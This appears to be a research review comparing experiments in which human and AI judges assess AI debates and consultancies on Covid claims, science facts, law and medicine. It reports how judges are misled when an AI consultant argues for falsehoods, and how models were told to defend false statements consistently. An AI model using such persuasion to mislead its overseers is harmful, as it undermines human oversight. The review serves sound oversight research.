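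The freelancers' research had some value, since it raised their confidence less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right. A separate group of ten people, who used the web but never saw GPT-4's answers, scored 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than any of the 106 people who had GPT-4's help. With only ten people, the group's true average could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 82%, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign them to the group at random.

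Participants in the first experiment scored 55% on law, medicine and Lojban questions without reference material, which makes the questions appear almost completely beyond them. The web-only group scored 73% on similar questions after 20 minutes of searching. GPQA's non-experts could also search, but would have scored an estimated 56% if its questions had offered two options. The law, medicine and Lojban questions were therefore hard to answer from memory but much easier to research than GPQA's.

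### Judges with opinions about Covid

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues studied whether debate works on people who already hold strong views. They asked people to judge whether each of 121 claims about Covid was true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viruses than surgical ones. The claims came from an existing dataset whose makers had experts check them against journal articles.

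The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about Covid and 34 sceptics, chosen from 650 candidates. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had reference sources to cite. Debate and consultancy each lasted three rounds, and the judges could ask questions. Each judge assessed the claim before and after the session, so the direct and assisted answers come from the same person on the same claim.

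| | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Its advantage over consultancy was large among mainstream judges, but among sceptics it was too small to rule out chance. There were 448 sessions of each kind, but they came from only 68 people.

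Consultancy did badly because half of the consultants argued for the wrong verdict. From the counts that Rahman and colleagues report, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. Results were very similar in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, where participants were right about 82% of the time when the model's direct answer was right and about 38% when it was wrong. The studies used different models and questions, but in both, people were right less than half of the time when their only adviser was wrong.

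The same figures suggest that if the consultant chose its own verdict and judges responded to it in the same way, judges would match debate's 70% once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, judges would score 79%, but they would score 90% by always agreeing with it. Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy therefore doesn't show that people should hold a debate instead of believing a good model.

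Debate did give judges a better idea of when they were right than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they would have scored better by always saying 50%.

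### Debates on unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, deals with subjects on which most people have only weak opinions. They picked ten developments in science and technology, including nuclear fusion, 3D-printed organs and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. Each pair has a true statement, such as that the Joint European Torus set a record by producing 59 megajoules of fusion energy, and a false one, in this case that the machine never created a plasma.

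Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgements in five experiments that included debate, consultancy and group discussion. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers told it to keep its story consistent when defending a false statement, so that it would not drift towards agreeing with its opponent. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general subject, for example that nobody has ever achieved controlled fusion.

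In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In the consultancy experiment, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance, though judges became more confident. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges in the debate experiment and 80 in the consultancy experiment.

The 16-point gain is less impressive than it looks because the debate group began well below 50%. If many of the first answers were guesses and people had guessed again, accuracy would have risen towards 50% without any debate. With 92 judges, a final score of 57.6% is hard to distinguish from chance, and the final scores for debate and consultancy are too close to show that debate was better. The evidence is stronger when Carro and colleagues add the people who read a debate before discussing it in a group. The combined set of judges was right about 61% of the time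 after reading, which is unlikely to be luck.

AI judges started in a very different place on the same statements:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among these AI judges, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues think that most of the facts were in the models' training data, which left the stronger models little to learn from a debate. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, had more room to improve but finished slightly below chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too weak to assess their arguments. Their human judges complicate this idea, because the humans started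 with lower accuracy than any of these models and still improved.

Carro and colleagues also planted false beliefs in the AI judges through their instructions, to make them more like the human participants. Accuracy before the debate fell to about 50%, averaged across judges with true and false beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro then gained ten points from debate and GPT-4o gained seven, while the other three large models barely changed. Debate therefore helped some judges much more than others, even though their starting accuracy was nearly the same.

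### The missing experiment on GPQA

Searches in October 2026 found no study in which human non-experts judged debates or consultancies on GPQA's questions. The closest was by Kenton and colleagues, whose judges were all AI models. The experiments with human judges covered exam questions, stories, law, medicine, Lojban, Covid and popular science.

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt at a harder test, in which people who could not program heard AI models argue over which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, then had to choose one. Non-programmers can't easily look up the answer, and running the code shows for certain which output is correct, so the design avoids two of GPQA's problems. The researchers dropped the project after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus could not argue well enough for wrong answers to easy questions.

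Claude Opus 4.5's role in Carro and colleagues' debates suggests that newer models may be better at this. For a GPQA experiment with human judges, the cost of finding suitable people and paying them to spend long enough on each question would now be a bigger limit than the debaters' ability.

### Unaided accuracy and the benefit of help

If difficulty for an unaided judge predicted the value of help, people who did worse alone should gain more:

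| Experiment | Help | Alone | With help | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU | Chat with a model | 57% | 75% | +18 |
| Bowman and colleagues, timed QuALITY | Chat with a model | 49% | 77% | +28 |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Chat with a model | 55% | 71% | +16 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63% | 70% | +7 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61% | 60% | −1 |
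| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41% | 58% | +16 |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51% | 49% | −3 |

(Bowman and colleagues' questions have four options and the others have two, so equal percentages do not mean equal knowledge.)

Carro and colleagues' consultancy judges began almost exactly at chance and did not improve, although they had plenty of room to. Recchia and colleagues' participants began only four points higher and gained 16 points. The most obvious difference is that Recchia and colleagues' model usually gave the right answer, while Carro and colleagues' consultant argued for the wrong one half of the time. A judge who knows little has to rely on what the AI system tells her, so her accuracy rises and falls with the system's.

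Other research on people working with AI fits this explanation. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but usually did better than either alone when the people were better. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 95 participants judged tutors' praise of students with advice from GPT-4. Non-tutors gained more accuracy than experienced tutors because they followed the advice more consistently, while the tutors often overruled GPT-4 when it was right.

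A bigger gain among less competent judges is therefore poor evidence that an oversight protocol works best where the expert gap is largest. Cases where the AI system is wrong are a better test, as with open consultancy.

Comparisons within a single experiment give slightly better support for the idea that less certain judges need more help. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate beat consultancy by 20 points among judges who started with low confidence and by seven among those who started with high confidence. Carro and colleagues found that less confident judges gained about four points more from debate, a difference that chance could explain. Both studies measured how sure each person was about a particular claim, which a non-expert group's average score does not measure. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants similarly reported whether they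 knew the answer to a problem, might solve it with more time, or could not solve it.

None of these experiments fully measured the gap between expert and non-expert accuracy. Bowman and colleagues took their expert scores from earlier publications. Recchia and colleagues had specialists verify the answers, and Rahman and colleagues relied on experts' earlier checks, but neither group reported how accurately experts answered the same questions unaided. Carro and colleagues wrote their statements from sources such as NASA's website and had no specialist check them, so they assumed that experts would do well.

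The evidence on non-experts is also incomplete. Only Recchia and colleagues' group of ten answered with web access and no help from AI, and they did rather well. A non-expert with a search engine could presumably refute many of Carro and colleagues' statements within a minute. The gains from debate in these studies therefore come from people who had not looked up the answer, and it is unknown whether debate helps people on questions they still get wrong after a long search.
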